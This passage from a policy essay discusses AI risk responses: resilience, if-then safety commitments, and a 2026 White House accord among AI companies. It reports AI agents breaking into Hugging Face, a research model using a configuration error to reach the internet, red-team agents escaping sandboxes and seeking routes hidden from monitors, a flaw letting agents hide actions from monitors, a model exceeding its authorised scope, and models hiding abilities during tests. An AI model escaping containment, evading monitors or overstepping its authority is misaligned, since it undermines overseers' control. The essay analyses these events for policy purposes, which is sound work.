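One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into giving away a password. An AI company can't reliably stop its model from writing such emails, because an email asking someone to open a document looks the same whether or not the sender is honest. But email providers can filter suspicious messages, and banks can ask for more than a password. These defences work whether the criminal wrote the email himself or used AI. Similarly, a hospital that has practised working without its computers can cope when an AI attack, a human attack or a flood disables them.

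They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means keeping the most capable models in the hands of a few trusted companies. If everyone's safety depends on keeping a model secret, a single theft or a good copy could remove the protection all at once. Restricting access also concentrates power in those companies.

Resilience requires less foresight than the other three answers, but it takes time, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of slow adoption weakens their case for it. If hospitals and power companies take decades to adopt AI, they may also take years to adopt defences against it, while attackers have no procurement rules to follow. For example, the Straits Times reports that in February 2026 programmers corrected an error in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, without knowing that it was a security flaw. They released no new version at the time, so users kept the faulty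 one. OpenAI's agents later found that an attacker could use the error to take over other people's systems, and the programmers published updated versions only after OpenAI told them.

The episode also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since an AI system found the flaw and helped get it fixed. Defenders may gain as much from AI as attackers if they install the fixes. But for some weapons, attack may remain much easier than defence. A city can prepare for an engineered virus with good ventilation and stocks of masks and still lose many people before anyone has a vaccine.

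### If-then commitments

Many AI companies have adopted if-then commitments, which are meant to avoid both acting too early and waiting too long. A company names a dangerous ability in advance and promises that if tests find it in a model, the company will have a particular safeguard in place before going further. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company might have to protect the model from theft and block requests about dangerous germs. The strictest commitments require a company to stop if it doesn't have the safeguard.

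Such a commitment does not require a forecast of when the ability will arrive. People who expect it next year can sign the same promise as people who expect it in 2050, who will think it little burden for now. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntary. The EU's computing threshold works similarly but uses the amount of computing used in training as a rough substitute for ability.

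A commitment can cover only the abilities someone thought to name. It also fails if the model hides an ability during testing, if the safeguard doesn't work, or if the company breaks or rewrites the promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Several of these weaknesses mattered in 2026.

In February, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This makes the promise depend on other companies, which makes some sense. Suppose three equally capable companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster if they continue. If all three continue, there is a 27% chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.9³). If one of them pauses, the chance is still 19%, and that company alone bears the losses from pausing.

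But 19% is much better than 27%. Companies are also most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, which is when Anthropic's new condition releases it from its pledge. A law that applied to all three companies could lower the chance much more than any one of them could by stopping alone.

OpenAI, by contrast, did pause some training. On 7 August it decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in OpenAI's own framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring to all work in which Astra used tools. It also interrupted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.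 OpenAI took these steps because the model might be dangerous, without waiting for proof, and a commitment should work this way if tests are unreliable.

The case is a less clear test of the commitment itself, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before. We can't tell how much the company would have done in response to a test result alone. This matters because the commitment is much less useful if OpenAI keeps it only after an accident, rather than in time to prevent one.

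The new controls did not prevent another escape. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its secure environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, but found no route that they could both exploit easily and hide from the monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

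Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it actually used, but The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal. If-then commitments mostly cover what a model is able to do, but OpenAI was worried about what this model tended to do. A framework that listed only dangerous abilities might have let it through.

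These decisions show that a leading company will accept real delays for safety, which many critics doubted. They are weaker evidence about what it would do if a safeguard took a year to build, because the training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. In each case OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

### The White House accord

The US government's main response that autumn was to ask the companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of all of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety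 Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and the text says Congress might later make the measures law.

The accord doesn't name any ability or behaviour that would oblige a company to stop, so it is not an if-then commitment. Its main advantage is that it requires no forecast and very little agreement about AI's dangers, which is probably why companies with such different views could sign it within weeks of the summer's accidents. It may also make a later law easier to pass, because the companies will already have the auditors and procedures the law would require.

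But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that finds too many problems may worry about losing the contract. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also lacks a common testing method. The draft bill of June would have partly addressed these problems by licensing auditors and giving them full access to a developer's records and staff.

On 3 December officials met the companies to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company should have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January. It will be fairly easy to see whether they have hired auditors, but much harder to judge whether their models have become safer,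 because two auditors using different tests could give the same model opposite results.
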